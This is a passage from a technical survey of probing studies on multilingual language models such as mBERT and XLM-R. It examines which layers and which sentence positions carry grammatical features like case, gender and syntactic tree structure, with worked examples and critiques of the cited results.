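Learned layer weights are easy to misread because they also compensate for differences in vector length. Suppose layers 0 and 1 are equally useful, but layer 0's vectors are a tenth as long. For both to contribute equally, the probe must give layer 0 a weight of 0.91 and layer 1 a weight of 0.09, as if layer 0 held nearly all the information. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found such an imbalance in XLNet, a relative of BERT whose embedding vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers. An earlier study had concluded from learned weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding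 layer for coreference. BERT's vectors are similar in length across layers, so the problem is smaller, but Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even minor differences might affect the weights. Scaling all vectors to the same length before blending them helps.

The centre of gravity also doesn't show how the weights are spread across layers. A value of 6 could come from a sharp peak at layer 6 or from 13 equal weights. The weights in the mBERT probes of Acs and colleagues were so even that the centre has to fall between 4.7 and 7.3, whichever layers have the largest weights.

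Separate probes avoid these problems, but they don't show whether two layers supply the same information. Two probes with 90% accuracy could fail on the same words or on different ones. Tenney and colleagues therefore also trained a series of probes, each of which could use layer ℓ and all the layers below it, and recorded the gain from each added layer:

Δ_ℓ = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

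The gain from adding a layer is sometimes negative because the extra input gives the probe more ways to overfit, even though the probe could in principle ignore a useless layer.

### The early picture from English and Dutch

Tenney and colleagues applied both measures to English BERT on eight tasks. Both placed part-of-speech tags earliest, followed by phrase types, dependency labels, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference, which is roughly the order of the steps in older language-processing software. In BERT, word-level grammar thus seemed to belong to the lower layers. At layer 0, a probe with no access to context got 89% of the part-of-speech tags right.

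The two measures gave different depths, however. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains for many tasks came at layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated at layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow cues that are enough for most examples. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. This makes sense if the upper layers keep the information from the lower ones and add what the hard cases need. The gains would then show where a feature becomes readable for most words, and the weights would show where the last improvements happen, so neither measure identifies a single layer for a task.

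De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, compared mBERT with BERTje, a BERT model trained only on Dutch, using Dutch data for part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, named entities and coreference. The order of the tasks across the layers was roughly the same as in English. The learned layer weights always peaked at an earlier layer for mBERT than for BERTje, and declined towards the top layers in both models.

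De Vries and colleagues suggest that the top layers have to turn their vectors back into specific subwords, and that mBERT may have to start doing this earlier because of its large vocabulary and many languages. This is plausible but thinly supported, because the comparison covers only one language and one monolingual model. It also relies mostly on learned weights and doesn't check whether the vectors of the two models differ in length across layers.

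The first half of the explanation has better support. Fayyaz and colleagues measured description length at each layer of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. In all three models, the labels were most compressible in the middle layers and less so at the top. The best layers came later in ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another model has replaced rather than restore the originals. This is what one would expect if restoring words makes grammar harder to read near the top.

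De Vries and colleagues also looked at which Dutch words the probes got wrong. They trained a part-of-speech probe on each of the 13 sets of vectors in both models, and all 26 probes were right on the same 85% of the test words. Among the remaining 1,720 words, closed classes such as pronouns and determiners improved over about the first six layers and then mostly stayed level. Nouns became recognisable early, verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs got harder to identify in the later layers. A peak in overall accuracy at layer 6 averages over these differences. Sometimes a single-layer probe got worse at a layer that still improved the blended probe, so the layer had added some information and made other information less accessible.

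### mBERT and XLM-R on 247 tasks

Acs and colleagues also trained a probe on each layer alone for their case, gender, number and tense tasks. Averaged over all 247 tasks, the probes on the embedding layer and the lower layers scored about 10 percentage points below the probe on the weighted sum of all 13 layers. The gap shrank gradually with depth and was close to zero in the upper layers.

At the embedding layer, mBERT's accuracy was 80.0% and XLM-R's was 82.2%. After the first layer the two were nearly level, at 81.9% and 82.2%. Acs and colleagues take this as further evidence that XLM-R has the better vocabulary and subword vectors. Both models scored below the character LSTM's 85.0% at both layers, so the evidence that mBERT encodes these features has to come from its higher layers.

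Concatenating the vectors from all layers did slightly better than taking their weighted sum. But it makes the probe's input 13 times longer and gives the probe about 500,000 parameters instead of 39,000, so we can infer little about the model from the small gain.

The learned weights can also be a poor guide to which layers the features can be read from. The probe weighted the 13 sets of vectors almost equally, although the lower layers scored about ten points lower than the upper ones when tested alone. Averaging preserves the upper layers' information, so unequal weights would probably have improved the probe's accuracy very little.

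Some of the improvement with depth may come from attention mixing a word's other subwords into the last one, which helps the probe even if the model makes no use of the neighbouring words. The average over layers can't separate this effect from the use of context to resolve forms that are ambiguous even as whole words.

### When the measure changes the best layer

Lower layers also have an advantage when layers are compared by accuracy, because their vectors often make it easier to recognise the word, which is a strong clue to its grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that this matters when comparing the two contextual layers of ELMo. A linear probe for part-of-speech tags was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4).

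Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may rely on word identity, and that this may be harder to get from the second layer. They offer this as a simpler explanation than the second layer representing parts of speech better. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe and both tasks, but in their own results the bilinear probe on dependency edges is an exception. Its selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, and its accuracy was 5.2 points higher on the first.

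Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, dealt with word identity more directly by asking what a layer adds to the embedding layer. Let B be the word's vector at the embedding layer, R its vector at the layer under study, and T the label. Conditional probing estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

which is the usable information that R adds to B, with linear classifiers as the family V. The researcher trains one classifier on B joined to a vector of zeros and another on B joined to R, and subtracts the second loss from the first. The usual comparison trains the second classifier on R alone.

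A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a feature has two equally common values, so its entropy is 1 bit. The word form determines the value for 80% of words and gives no clue for the other 20%, so a classifier on B is left with 0.2 bits of uncertainty. Now suppose a layer encodes the feature only for the ambiguous 20%. A classifier on this layer alone is left with 0.8 bits, and the usual comparison gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, even though the layer has the information that B lacks. A classifier on both vectors has no uncertainty left, so the conditional measure is 0.2 bits, all the uncertainty that remained with B alone.

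Pimentel and colleagues' "gain" from mBERT over static vectors is the usual comparison, which does not condition on the static vectors. With classifiers of unlimited capacity, conditioning would give the same result, because the static vector is a function of the contextual one. With real probes the results can differ, and conditioning on fastText might have removed some of the negative gains in languages like Turkish.

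Hewitt and colleagues report these results for ELMo, in bits:

| Task | Usual: layer 1 | Usual: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

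The first layer still scores higher on parts of speech, but its lead is at most half as large. In theory the conditional figure can't be lower than the usual one, so the 0.17 for sentiment must reflect estimation error, and differences of 0.01 bits are too small to rely on.

The effect was clearer in the 12 layers of RoBERTa. By the usual comparison, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available at the embedding layer faded, while the rest persisted much deeper. The differences between layers shrank for dependency labels, and the results for named entities and sentiment did not change.

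Acs and colleagues interpret their layer results as support for this finding and as evidence against the older view that such grammar is encoded in the lower layers. The two studies are compatible but measure different things. Hewitt and colleagues used English text and did not test mBERT. Acs and colleagues did not condition on the embedding layer, although their split by word form removes some of the same advantage.

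### Inflection and word identity in newer models

Li and Subramani also compared the layers of their 25 models in a study revised in 2026. The models include mT5, a multilingual model with separate networks for reading and writing text, and Qwen2.5, a family of multilingual models that read only the preceding context. The table shows their results for linear probes at five depths, from the embedding layer (0%) to the last layer (100%). All figures are percentages or percentage points.

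| Model, language | Measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, English | Inflection, accuracy | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| | Inflection, selectivity | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| | Lexeme, accuracy | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| mT5-base, Russian | Inflection, accuracy | 88.2 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| | Inflection, selectivity | 38.8 | 41.8 | 54.8 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
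| | Lexeme, accuracy | 48.0 | 76.6 | 66.6 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Russian | Inflection, accuracy | 85.0 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 95.4 |
| | Inflection, selectivity | 51.7 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| | Lexeme, accuracy | 31.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 |

A linear probe can read inflection from nearly every layer. In BERT and mT5, accuracy peaks in the middle layers, while selectivity peaks at the last layer. The two measures disagree in a similar way in ELMo. Selectivity rises with depth because random labels become harder to memorise, while accuracy on inflection barely changes.

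Li and Subramani report a typical selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6, but selectivity is lower at the embedding layer. In English, no model exceeds 0.35 there, while all of them lie between 0.41 and 0.69 from the middle layer upwards. At the embedding layer of Pythia-6.9B, an English model, the probe gets 94.2% on inflection and 92.5% on random labels, so the inflection score is hardly evidence of grammar.

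BERT's 93.4% at the embedding layer is also much higher than the 80.0% that Acs and colleagues found for mBERT. This is partly because English has few inflectional categories and partly because Li and Subramani's training and test data share many words, as the high scores on random labels show.

Li and Subramani summarise word identity as strong in early layers and fading with depth, with selectivity near zero throughout. In Russian, however, their multilingual models start out weaker. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the lexeme rises from 31.5% to 96.0% in the first quarter of the network before declining. The probe uses the last subword, which in Russian is often just an ending, so the model's layers must first add information from the rest of the word. The same process probably accounts for part of mBERT's rise from the embedding layer.

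In the newer multilingual models, as in mBERT, accuracy on inflection improves markedly above the embedding layer and then stays nearly level, although it is lower for Turkish, at roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The pattern is therefore not limited to masked language models or to models of mBERT's size. Learned layer weights would be a particularly poor tool for some of the newer models because they would have to correct for very large differences in scale. Individual activation values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

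Li and Subramani's probes for inflection did worse on the output of the attention heads than on the full layer vectors at nearly all depths. They also shifted word vectors from one inflectional category towards another, for example from past tense to the *-ing* form. This changed the probe's prediction at least 98% of the time at almost every layer of most models. They measured only the probe's output, so the result confirms that simple directions separate the categories but doesn't show whether the model's own predictions would change.

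### Why so many studies name the middle layers

In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 56 probing studies report where in the model syntactic information was easiest to recover, most often the middle layers. This seems to conflict with the findings that probes do as well on mBERT's upper layers as on a blend of all its layers, and that selectivity peaks at BERT's last layer.

Much of the conflict comes from reducing a layer-by-layer curve to its highest point. By that measure, BERT-base would count as evidence for the middle layers because of a 2.6-point lead over the last layer in English inflection. Most of the studies also measure accuracy, which word identity raises in the lower layers, and the decline near the top is expected in models that have to restore the original words. Graichen and colleagues note that the studies usually describe the middle layers as stronger, without claiming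 that other layers lack the information, and that the line between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective.

The review also differs in covering syntax, and syntactic relations may well peak at a different depth from case or number. In RoBERTa, conditioning on the embedding layer changed the results for parts of speech more than for dependency labels, so even two closely related properties of the same words do not necessarily vary across layers in the same way.

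## Experiments that mask or shuffle parts of the sentence

Accuracy on grammatical features rises from mBERT's lower layers to its upper ones, but that alone doesn't show where in the sentence the added information comes from. To find out, Acs and colleagues hid or rearranged some of the words in every probing sentence, trained a new probe on the changed sentences, and measured how far its accuracy fell.

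### Five ways to disturb a sentence

The table shows the changes on a made-up sentence whose target word is *read* and whose correct label is past tense. Each box stands for mBERT's mask symbol. The other columns give the average percentage accuracy over the 247 tasks for mBERT, XLM-R and the character LSTM.

| Change | Example | mBERT | XLM-R | Character LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last night I read your long letter twice | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
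| Target masked | Last night I ▢ your long letter twice | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |
| Order shuffled | letter read twice your I last long night | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| Two words before masked | Last ▢ ▢ read your long letter twice | 88.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Two words after masked | Last night I read ▢ ▢ letter twice | 89.1 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Two words on each side masked | Last ▢ ▢ read ▢ ▢ letter twice | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

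According to Ács's (2024) slides on this work, *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models*, the team retrained the probe for each kind of change. If they had reused the original probe, accuracy might have fallen only because the probe had never been trained on vectors from masked sentences. With retraining, the fall measures the information that a probe can no longer get from what is left. However, mBERT itself stayed frozen, and its training text contained no shuffled sentences, so some of the loss from shuffling may come from mBERT processing unfamiliar input poorly.

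Acs and colleagues express each loss as a share of the original accuracy:

effect = 1 − (accuracy after the change ÷ original accuracy)

For mBERT with the target masked, the effect is 1 − 75.8/90.4, or about 16.2%. A negative effect means the change improved the probe's accuracy. The paper averages the effects of individual tasks, so its figures can differ slightly from those calculated from average accuracies. For shuffling, it reports 6.7%, while the average accuracies give 6.4%.

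Masking the target lowers accuracy the most, but mBERT still reaches 75.8%, far above the 41.0% from always choosing the most common label. The context often helps identify the missing word's features. In *Die Frau sieht den* ▢, for example, the article *den* is enough to show that a masculine singular object follows. The task also resembles mBERT's training, in which it predicts masked tokens. The character LSTM has no such training and falls to 60.2%.

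Masking two words on each side lowers mBERT's score by 4.4 points, which is more than the sum of the drops from masking only the left side (2.0 points) and only the right side (1.3 points). The two sides therefore contain some of the same information, and a probe can often use one when the other is masked.

### Where the losses fall

Verbs usually carry their own endings, and shuffling the sentence has little or no effect on verb tasks other than case. Masking the target word or shuffling the sentence barely affects the results for adjective gender and number. An adjective shares these features with its noun, so a probe can recover them from the noun when the adjective is masked, and from the adjective's own ending when the sentence is shuffled. Case depends most on neighbouring words.

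The sharpest contrast is between the Uralic languages (Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian) and the Indic ones (Hindi and Urdu). In the Uralic tasks, masking the target has an effect of over 20%, while shuffling has almost none, because case endings mark the case wherever the word stands. For example, the Finnish word *talossa* ("in the house") keeps its case ending *-ssa* in any position.

Shuffling has a larger effect on the Indic tasks than on those of any other family, while masking the target usually changes little. In Hindi *ghar mein* ("in the house"), *mein* is a postposition, a separate word that works like an English preposition but follows the noun. A noun before a postposition takes the oblique case, but *ghar* looks the same with or without one. Masking the two words after the target has an effect of over 20% on Indic case tasks, while masking the two words before it has almost none.

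Acs and colleagues first suspect that the complexities of Indic word order overwhelm the models. They later point to postpositions, a better explanation because it accounts for the direction of the effect. The averages for language families still need caution, because variation within a family is often larger than the average effect.

### Shapley values for nine positions

Masking one position at a time misses information that two positions share, since either can supply it when the other is masked. Acs and colleagues therefore also computed Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The players here are nine positions: the target, each of the three words on either side, all words further left, and all words further right.

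The value of a set of positions S is the accuracy when only those positions are visible, rescaled so that a fully masked sentence scores 0 and an intact one 100:

v(S) = 100 × (Acc_S − Acc_masked) / (Acc_intact − Acc_masked)

The Shapley value of position *i* is its average contribution when it joins a set of other positions:

φ(i) = (1/9) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(8, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that exclude *i*, and C(8, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S, so every size counts equally. The paper writes v(S) as 100 minus the fraction above, which fits its description only if Acc_S is the accuracy with the positions in S masked. Both versions give the same Shapley values.

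A made-up example with two positions, the target and the word before it, shows how the division works. Suppose accuracy is 40% with both masked, 60% with only the preceding word visible, 80% with only the target visible and 90% with both visible. The rescaled values are 0, 40, 80 and 100. The target adds 80 if it is unmasked first and 60 if it is unmasked second, so its Shapley value is the average, 70. The preceding word adds 40 or 20, so its value is 30.

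Nine positions have 2⁹ = 512 possible subsets, so each task needs 512 experiments, or 126,464 per model for all the tasks. Acs and colleagues ran each of these only once instead of ten times. The average shares, in percent, are:

| Model | Target | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 58.9 | 24.3 | 16.7 |
| XLM-R | 54.4 | 27.0 | 18.6 |
| Character LSTM | 79.0 | 15.7 | 5.3 |

Masking the target word alone lowered mBERT's score by 14.6 points, which is 30% of the 49.4-point gap between its score on intact sentences and the score from always guessing the most common label. The target's share of 58.9% is about twice that, because the target and its neighbours supply some of the same information. Words more than three places away account for only 11.0% in mBERT.

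### The Hindi and Urdu exceptions

Acs and colleagues discuss individual tasks only for XLM-R, since mBERT shows the same tendencies. In most tasks the target word has the largest share. The word just before it has the largest share in 16 tasks, the word just after it in 11, and the second word after it in one, which tests grammatical case in Hindi adjectives.

Case in Hindi and Urdu departs furthest from the average. For Hindi nouns, the next word, where the postposition stands, has a share of 67.7%, compared with 10.4% over all tasks. For adjectives, the second word to the right dominates, which is the position of the postposition *mein* in *bare ghar mein*, "in the big house". The paper gives this share as 59% in one passage and 82% in another, and its figures for proper nouns also disagree (72–73% and 64.9% for Hindi). The pattern is the same with either set of figures, but the exact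 shares are unreliable.

For Hindi proper nouns, the target's own share is minus 12%, so the probe does better on average when the name is hidden. A name's form seldom shows its case, and none of the names in the test set were targets in training, so the probe is probably overfitting to mostly irrelevant detail in the name's vector.

Other exceptions also follow the grammar. For German noun case, the word before the noun, typically an article, matters more than the noun. For the gender of Czech adjectives, the most informative word is the next one, usually the noun that the adjective describes.

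### Do preceding words matter more?

Acs and colleagues' main finding from these experiments is that preceding words are more informative than following ones. This holds in 172 of the 247 tasks, and for mBERT the average share of the preceding words is about 45% larger than that of the following words. Both models process text in both directions, and randomly initialised versions show no such asymmetry. In the character LSTM, a different kind of network, the asymmetry is even stronger.

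The paper supports the count with a sign test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. It reports a p-value of 6.26 × 10⁻⁵, but an ordinary two-sided test on 172 out of 247 gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The smaller value would support the claim more strongly, but neither is a good measure of the evidence, because the tasks are not independent. The Russian tasks all draw on the same treebanks, and many of the Slavic tasks involve similar noun phrases in related languages. If the same proportion came from 42 independent languages (29 of 42), the p-value would be about 0.02. With ten independent families (7 of 10), it would be 0.34.

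The sample also favours the result, because most of its languages are Indo-European and put prepositions, and often articles, before the noun. Hindi and Urdu show how case is affected when such words follow the noun. Japanese, which marks case with particles after the noun, is not in the data. Full stops may also contribute a little to the result, since they count as words, come after the target and carry almost no information about case or gender.

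The shares support the claim that, in this mostly European sample, the words before a target usually help a probe more than the words after it. Acs and colleagues go further and conclude that grammatical features more commonly spread forwards, from earlier words to later ones. This doesn't follow, because a probe can use information from the left even when the feature spreads backwards. In *den Hund*, the noun determines the gender of the article, but a probe for the gender of *Hund* still benefits from *den*.

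### The model or the languages?

The five changes affect mBERT and XLM-R in nearly the same way, with correlations close to 1 between the two models' effects. Their Shapley values are also close. The absolute differences between the two models on the same task, summed over the nine positions, average 0.206 (with shares written as fractions), compared with 0.492 between a task and the overall average. Acs and colleagues conclude that the experiments are more informative about morphology than about the models.

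This is largely right for the pattern of positions. The word after a Hindi noun is important because of how Hindi works, and a competent model of any design should reflect that. But agreement between mBERT and XLM-R is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have the same architecture and nearly the same training method, and the probes used the same sentences. The LSTM is a more independent check, and its results match in direction but not in size. Context contributes 41.1% for mBERT and 21.0% for the LSTM on identical sentences, so how much a probe gains from context depends on the model.

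A position may have a small share because the word there doesn't reveal the feature, or because the model doesn't carry that word's information into the target's vector. Shuffling or masking neighbours hardly affects probes on random models, so mBERT must have learned to bring in the context that its probes benefit from. This doesn't show that mBERT's own predictions rely on that context.

The results also show roughly which languages respond alike to these changes. Acs and colleagues represented each language by the effects of five changes to the sentence on each of 14 combinations of feature and word class, then clustered the languages. Because single runs were unstable, they ran the clustering 100 times with three to eight clusters and counted how often each pair of languages fell in the same cluster. When the effects were measured on XLM-R, most language families stayed together. Hindi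 and Urdu nearly always formed their own cluster, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian were grouped with Basque and Turkish, and German was usually separate from the other Germanic languages.

Missing tasks probably shaped some of these clusters. Where a language lacked a task, Acs and colleagues filled the gap with the average over the other languages. English has two tasks, so 60 of its 70 values are averages. Basque, Turkish and the Uralic languages have no gender, so they have identical values in all 20 gender columns, which pulls them together even if their other effects differ. The feature, such as noun case or verb tense, predicts where information lies better than the language does. The Shapley values of individual tasks differed from the average for their language by 0.37, but from the average for their feature by only 0.25.

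### Probes that detect a disturbed sentence

Other researchers have instead tested whether a probe can tell disturbed sentences from intact ones. Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova (2021), in *Morph Call*, built 46 tasks in English, French, German and Russian from UD sentences. Some resemble the experiments above, such as the masked-token tasks, in which a probe uses the vector of the mask symbol to decide whether the hidden word has a feature such as number at all. For the detection tasks, the researchers removed words or put one word into the wrong form, as in "It make a huge difference". They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the altered sentences from the average of each sentence's subword vectors.

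Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares mBERT's score, averaged over its layers, with the best score from five simple baselines, which use sentence length, counts of character sequences or subwords, or averaged fastText vectors.

| Change to detect | Language | Training examples | mBERT | Best baseline |
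|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles removed | German | 99,669 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Common function words removed | Russian | 38,838 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Wrong case of subject | Russian | 18,897 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Wrong number of subject | Russian | 9,293 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Wrong number of subject | English | 471 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Wrong number of verb | German | 26,415 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Wrong number of verb | English | 1,115 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
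| Wrong person of verb | Russian | 5,240 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wrong number of "this" or "these" | German | 4,804 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The highest scores are the least informative, as with German sentences whose articles are removed. These are easy to spot by counting words, and the baselines do at least as well as mBERT. The results for Russian subjects with the wrong number or case are better evidence, because mBERT beats word counts by 10 to 15 points and detecting these errors requires comparing the subject with the rest of the sentence.

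mBERT's failure on English agreement errors is weak evidence that its vectors miss them. The subject task has 471 training examples for a classifier with 768 inputs, and only 60 test examples. Averaging over the whole sentence also dilutes a change to a single word. A probe on the verb's own vector might well do better.

Mikhailov and colleagues found that removed words were easiest to detect from layers 3 to 8, and wrong word forms from layers 5 to 12. They also fine-tuned the models to tag parts of speech, which often lowered their scores on the masked-token tasks. mBERT's score for grammatical number in Russian fell from 0.71 to 0.50. Tagging relies on visible words, so fine-tuning for it may not preserve the ability to infer hidden ones.

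In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) compared mBERT with mBART, a multilingual model whose training includes restoring shuffled text. They trained no classifier, and instead used 10,000 pairs of intact and altered sentences for each of three changes to word order in English, Swedish and Russian. One change reorders words inside a phrase, as in "He did not go school to yesterday". Another moves whole clauses, and the third shuffles the whole sentence.

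To test how much structure survives, one study built trees for each sentence in two ways. One method linked words that attend strongly to each other, and the other used a measure of how much hiding one word affects the model's output for another. The study scored each tree against the Universal Dependencies (UD) annotation and compared accuracy between the intact and the disturbed sentence. Phrase-level and clause-level changes made little or no difference, while full shuffling often damaged the trees. In one Swedish example, the trees from both the original and the phrase-shuffled sentence had 86% of the links right.

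A small difference can mean that the model recovers the structure despite the disturbance, but it can also mean that the trees were poor to begin with. For Swedish, mBART's trees were more accurate on the disturbed sentences than on the intact ones in most tasks. Taktasheva and colleagues attribute this to mBART's training on shuffled text, but noise in the trees could have the same effect. Some of the changes are also mild. Russian word order is flexible, so a sentence may still be acceptable after a clause is moved, and a small difference in that case does not necessarily mean that the model failed to detect the change.

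Taktasheva and colleagues also replaced the models' position vectors with random numbers or zeros, and this changed the attention trees only slightly. They infer that the models barely use word order to build syntactic structure. This fits their trees, but zeroing mBERT's position vectors did change the measure based on its output, so its predictions depend on position more than its attention trees suggest.

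mBERT's predictions also distinguish the kinds of disturbance. Taktasheva and colleagues hid each word in turn, added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to the correct words, and divided by sentence length. The scores were higher for sentences with a reordered phrase and much lower for those with moved clauses or fully shuffled words. This test involves neither a trained probe nor a tree, so it shows more directly than the others that word order affects what mBERT predicts.

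## Probes for syntactic trees

Case and number are properties of single words, so a classifier can predict them one word at a time. A syntactic tree connects all the words of a sentence, so a probe for it needs a different design. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for trees in the distances between the word vectors of English models. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, applied the same probe to mBERT in 11 languages.

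### Distances between words

The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) illustrates the method with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the sequence "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, *chef* is one link away from *was*, and *store* is four links away. The distances between every pair of words are enough to draw the whole tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

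Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that a model's vectors encode these distances along with much other information, and that a linear map can separate the two. Their probe is a matrix B that turns each word vector h into a new vector Bh. The squared distance between two words is then

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Training adjusts B to minimise

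Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

Here d_T(w_i, w_j) is the distance between words *i* and *j* in the annotated tree, and n_s is the number of words in sentence *s*. Dividing by n_s² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The probe must use the same matrix for all sentences.

The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. These links have no direction. To add direction, the researcher trains a second matrix, B, so that ‖Bh‖² approximates a word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. Of two connected words, the deeper one is the dependent.

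### A worked example

In "She reads long letters", *She* and *letters* attach to *reads*, and *long* attaches to *letters*. Suppose each of a model's vectors has only three numbers, the third of which marks nouns and pronouns, and training produces a matrix B with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). This matrix keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

| Word | h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0) |
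| reads | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| long | (−0.5, 1.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| letters | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |

The distances between the six pairs of words are:

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance with B | Squared distance without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She, reads | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| She, long | 3 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| She, letters | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| reads, long | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| reads, letters | 1 | 1 | 5 |
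| long, letters | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With B, the minimum spanning tree consists of *long–letters*, *She–reads* and *reads–letters*, the three links of the annotated tree. Without B, it consists of *She–letters*, *reads–long* and *long–letters*, and only the last is in the annotated tree. The errors with B add up to 2.5. The loss counts each pair in both orders and divides the total by 4², which gives 5/16, or about 0.31.

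The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of links that the probe gets right, here 100% with B and 33% without. Linking each word to the next would score 67%. The other common score is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. Measured from *She*, *reads* is closest in both the tree and the probe's output, followed by *letters* and then *long*, so the correlation is 1. Measured from *letters*, *reads* and *long* are equally close in the tree, but *long* is closer in the probe's output, so the correlation is 0.87. The average over the four words is 0.97. Hewitt and Manning averaged the correlations over sentences of the same length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

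They found that squared distances fit the trees better than plain ones and left the reason open. Geometry may be part of the reason. Take a noun with three dependents, each one link from the noun and two links from the others. With plain distances, every two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the noun, which is impossible for three. With squared distances, the dependents can lie on three perpendicular axes, each at distance 1 from the noun, and by Pythagoras the squared distance between any two of them is 2. Any tree fits exactly if each link has its own perpendicular direction. The example needs three directions and B has only two, so B cannot fit it exactly.

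### Scores for English models

These are results for newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank:

| Source of the tree | UUAS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Random layer on top of these word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
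| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The probe recovered little syntax from vectors without context, which suggests that it cannot learn to parse from word identity alone. The random layer is the fairer comparison, and BERT-base scores 20 points higher than it does. Scores stopped rising once B had 64 to 128 rows, so the tree seems to occupy a small part of the vectors. But a linear probe can still be large. With 64 rows of 768 numbers, B has 49,152 parameters, more than the mBERT probes for case and gender had.

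### mBERT in eleven languages

Chi and colleagues trained the probe on UD trees. Their random baseline keeps mBERT's trained subword and position vectors and randomizes the weights of the layers above them. The table shows the UUAS for the two baselines and for probes trained on different languages.

| Language | Each word linked to the next | Random layers | Same language | Best other language | All other languages | All 11 languages |
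|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 82.5 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
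| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Average | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

A probe trained and tested on the same language beat the better baseline by 22 points on average. The rank correlation averaged 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the random layers. Layers 7 and 8 gave the best results. B again needed no more than about 64 to 128 rows. The score for English, 80.1, was close to the 79.8 that Hewitt and Manning got from the English BERT-base, though on a different treebank.

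### Probes tested on other languages

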